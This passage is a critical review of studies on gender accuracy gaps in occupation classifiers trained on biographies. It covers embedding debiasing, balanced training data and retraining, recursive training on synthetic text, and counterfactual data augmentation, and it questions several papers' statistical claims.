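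Chance may explain some of these increases. Repeating a few biographies many times may also have led the classifier to memorise them. Either way, the balanced results are a poor basis for the paper's conclusion about embeddings. With balanced data, aligning both languages to Spanish, German or French gave gaps of 4.07 to 4.87 points, well below the 7.97 for alignment to English. Without balancing, Spanish was the only alternative tested, and it gave a larger gap than English, 3.49 points compared with 2.83.

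### Hindi, Bengali and Telugu

Bansal and colleagues removed gender from the embeddings by linear projection, which resembles the first step of strong debiasing but removes four gender directions instead of one. These are their results for each language on its own, using scrubbed biographies:

| Language | Average absolute gap, before | After | Overall gap, before | After | Occupations where the gap narrowed |
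|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.47 | 7.45 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 41% |
| Hindi | 6.76 | 7.76 | 1.83 | 2.63 | 65% |
| Bengali | 7.56 | 7.52 | 1.37 | 2.05 | 76% |
| Telugu | 7.50 | 7.28 | 1.42 | 1.45 | 35% |

The paper concludes that the method reduces bias in every language except Hindi. But the reductions are between 0.02 and 0.22 points, too small to distinguish from chance without repeated runs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The overall gap, which pools the occupations, grew in all four languages.

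The average gap can also rise even when the gap narrows in most occupations. In Hindi the gap narrowed in about two-thirds of the occupations, but the average rose by one point. If there were 17 occupations, which would fit the reported percentages, the gaps in the six that did not improve grew by more than 17 points in total. The reverse happened in Telugu, where the average fell although the gap narrowed in only about a third of the occupations.

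For aligned embeddings, Bansal and colleagues tested two multilingual versions of the method. One finds the gender directions from word pairs in all the languages together, and the other also gives each language an equal number of directions. They write that both versions "always outperform the original embedding", but their own results include three exceptions out of 24:

| Embeddings | Version | Gap before | Gap after |
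|---|---|---|---|
| English aligned to Telugu | All languages together | 7.58 | 8.06 |
| Bengali aligned to Telugu | All languages together | 6.91 | 7.01 |
| Telugu aligned to English | Equal numbers | 7.46 | 8.08 |

Across all 24 results, the gap falls by an average of 0.3 points, or 4%. The two versions share the same starting scores, so it is fairer to average them first. The gap then falls in nine of twelve cases. Twelve coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, and the evidence is weaker than that because the languages use translations of the same biographies, so the cases are not independent. The multilingual methods may have a small benefit, but these results don't establish it.

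Accuracy rose for both men and women in all 28 comparisons, usually by two to five points, which is too consistent to be luck. Removing directions from the embeddings can't give the classifier new information about people's occupations, so some other difference may be responsible, such as the scale of the new embeddings or the length of training. That difference could also have affected the gaps.

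### Balanced training data, and what retraining brings back

Orgad and colleagues changed the training data instead of the embeddings. Their classifiers consisted of the language model RoBERTa and a final layer that predicts an occupation from RoBERTa's representation of a biography. They trained both parts on the original biographies, on scrubbed ones, or on data balanced by oversampling or subsampling, and they trained each classifier ten times.

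They then froze RoBERTa and retrained only the final layer, using the original biographies. If the first round of training had removed the cause of the gaps from RoBERTa itself, the gaps should have stayed small. The table shows average absolute gaps, which are their sums divided by 28.

| First training data | Gap (points) | Gap after retraining | Correlation with women's share | Correlation after retraining |
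|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5 | 8.9 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 7.7 | 9.3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling had by far the largest effect, reducing the gap by 2.8 points with no loss of accuracy. With ten runs of each classifier, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But retraining brought back two of those points and most of the gap's correlation with women's share of each occupation. Scrubbing reduced the gap less, but retraining did not undo the reduction.

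Orgad and colleagues call the effect of subsampling superficial, because RoBERTa still contained the information that the final layer needed to recreate the gaps. Using that information makes the final layer more accurate on the original data but helps little on balanced data.

The word "superficial" could mislead, because the subsampled classifier did treat men and women more equally, and a company that uses it unchanged gets the full benefit. But the low score is no longer a reliable guide once someone retrains the final layer on new biographies or uses the same RoBERTa for another task, such as ranking CVs. Anyone making either change would need to measure the gap again.

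Some of the improvement remained after retraining, when the subsampled classifier's gap was still 1.1 points smaller than that of the classifier trained on the original data throughout. The gap's return also doesn't prove that RoBERTa was representing gender as such. Among nurses, the word "midwife" is a sign of a woman, but it is also evidence that someone is a nurse, so a good representation of occupations would keep it.

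Oversampling was less effective, although it also balances the numbers of men and women. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few people in the training data leads the model to learn correlations with gender. After retraining, the oversampled classifier had the largest gap of the four classifiers.

### Does gender information inside a model predict the gap?

Orgad and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could learn to predict gender from RoBERTa's representations. Their measure, compression, accounts for how much training data the classifier needs, and is higher when gender is easier to predict. Compression was 1.7 after training RoBERTa on scrubbed biographies, 3.6 on subsampled ones, 4.1 on the original ones and 8.5 on oversampled ones.

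Compression, the measure of gender information, accounted for only 5% of the variation in the summed gaps before retraining, but 45% after it. After retraining, the four kinds of training data also ranked in the same order on compression and on the summed gaps. With DeBERTa, another language model, the percentages were 0% before retraining and 20% after. So the amount of gender information barely predicts a classifier's current gaps, but it partly predicts the gaps that could appear if somebody retrained the classifier on unbalanced data.

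The results of Prost and colleagues fit this account. Their four classifiers were all trained on data with the original, unbalanced numbers of men and women, and the ones that revealed more about gender had larger gaps. The link did not hold in Orgad and colleagues' first round of training, where some classifiers were trained on balanced data, in which gender was less useful for predicting occupation. However, both studies compare only four kinds of classifier, so the relationship may not hold for other methods. Much of the 45% presumably reflects differences between the four kinds of training data rather than between runs on the same kind of data.

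Metrics based only on words are less informative. Orgad and colleagues also used CEAT, a version of the WEAT test for language models, and it accounted for no more than 4% of the variation in the summed gaps, before or after retraining.

The results for inBias, which compares distances between job titles and words like "he" and "she", are mixed. In the 16 comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, inBias and the average absolute gap moved in the same direction 14 times. The sizes of the changes correlated at about 0.57, although that figure depends partly on the very small German test set. Bansal and colleagues reduced inBias for English from 0.014 to 0.000, while the average absolute gap fell by 0.02 points. Across their twelve aligned pairs, the version that uses all languages together cut inBias by 57% and the gap by 4%.

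This contrast makes sense for scrubbed biographies. Linear projection makes neutral words equally close to "he" and "she", which is what inBias measures, but scrubbed biographies contain neither word. The classifier can still learn to use other words as proxies for gender, wherever they lie in the embedding space.

### Language models that learn from their own biographies

As language models write more of the text on the web, later models will learn from that text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tests whether this makes them less fair, in which case bias might grow without anyone intending it. The study uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters.

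The researchers first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies, with the same number for each occupation. They then had the model write new biographies and trained a model on those, repeating this process five times. In the seeded version, the model continued from the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the few-shot version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples. Recursive training started each round from the previous round's model, while iterative training always started from the same earlier model. For comparison, they also trained a model repeatedly on the human biographies.

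The paper tests each model on real biographies, with two occupations to choose from for each one. Its main text defines the score as the average of the squared gaps, but its tables report root-mean-square (RMS) gaps. The paper also lists the gap for each occupation, so we can calculate the average absolute gap. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | RMS gap (points) | Average absolute gap (points) | MMLU score |
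|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, first round | 13.2 | 7.9 | 42.1% |
| Human biographies, final round | 12.6 | not available | 34.6% |
| Seeded, recursive, final round | 19.4 | 13.2 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot, recursive, final round | 13.5 | 8.4 | 24.6% |
| Seeded, iterative, final round | 17.9 | 11.4 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, iterative, final round | 18.9 | 11.1 | 37.3% |

The comparison with human biographies is the best evidence that synthetic text increases the gaps. The RMS gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points in all five rounds with human text, and was above 13.2 in all 20 rounds with synthetic text. There seems to be only one run of each kind, and the scores are unstable; for example, three successive rounds of seeded iterative training gave 17.4, 14.2 and 18.3 points. But random variation is unlikely to explain why all 20 scores were higher than every score with human text.

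The study also concludes that fairness gets worse before the model's general abilities do. The clearest case is the first round of seeded iterative training, when the RMS gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. The researchers cite improving perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, as further evidence that the model still worked well. That evidence is weak because they measured perplexity on each round's training data, and a model can easily get better at predicting text that models wrote.

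Some of the largest changes followed gender stereotypes. With seeded recursive training, the gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 points to 49.0 in men's favour, and the gap for nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 in women's favour. The only alternative to "attorney" was "paralegal", so the model was mislabelling female attorneys as paralegals far more often than male ones. Having only two labels to choose from makes this confusion easy to see, but it also makes each gap depend heavily on which alternative the researchers picked.

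The accuracy gap can shrink while a model is getting worse, as it did in few-shot recursive training. The model's RMS gap rose to 18.8 points by the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. Over the same rounds, its accuracy on occupations fell from 78.9% to 71.7%, and its MMLU score fell to about the level of guessing. The gap for attorneys fell from 43.8 points to 0.2, probably because the model had started giving the same answer for nearly every attorney, which removes the gap without improving accuracy for men or women.

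### Debiasing language models in 2026

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on a common method that trains a model on sentences with the gendered words swapped. Such sentences can be unnatural, and training on them can make the model worse at language. Context-CDA uses a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discards the 30% of rewritten sentences about which the smaller model is most uncertain.

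On two intrinsic tests, which check how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, the ideal score is 50%:

| Model and test | Original | Ordinary swapping | Context-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, StereoSet | 59.95% | 58.55% | 57.75% |
| BERT, CrowS-Pairs | 58.01% | 54.96% | 53.43% |
| GPT-2, StereoSet | 63.17% | 57.34% | 56.13% |
| GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | 51.52% | 50.01% | 50.76% |

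Parihar and colleagues say that Context-CDA beats ordinary swapping on all the intrinsic measures of bias, but ordinary swapping did better in the last row. Context-CDA has a clearer advantage in preserving language ability. BERT preferred meaningful sentences to meaningless ones 78.7% of the time after Context-CDA and 68.4% after ordinary swapping, compared with 79.9% originally.

On Bias in Bios, Context-CDA only matched ordinary swapping for both BERT and GPT-2. Parihar and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. The tie shows that its more natural sentences did no harm, but gives no reason to prefer Context-CDA for reducing accuracy gaps. Parihar and colleagues describe their measure as the difference in true positive rates between men and women, but they don't explain how they combined the differences across occupations, and they plot the results without giving the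 numbers.

The order of training may explain the tie. The models were debiased on news articles before they were trained to classify biographies. As in Orgad and colleagues' retraining experiment, the training on biographies could teach a model to use gender again, even if the debiasing had worked. Training on balanced biographies would test this.

Large language models can also name an occupation without any training on the biographies, so there is no final layer to retrain. Lin and colleagues tested several debiasing methods on such models, with inconsistent results. Self-Debiasing lowered the RMS gap from 28.5 to 25.9 points on Llama 3.1 but raised it from 25.6 to 30.2 on the smaller Llama 3.2. Another method, DDP, lowered one summary of the gaps but raised another. Their own method did much better on Llama 3.1, but all these figures may depend on very few people.

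*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* covers more models, but compares the labels that women and men receive, not accuracy within each occupation. Neither study reports the average absolute gap, so we can't compare these models with the older classifiers, whose gap was about seven points. Both studies recorded an answer for every biography they tested, so the gap could be calculated from existing predictions.
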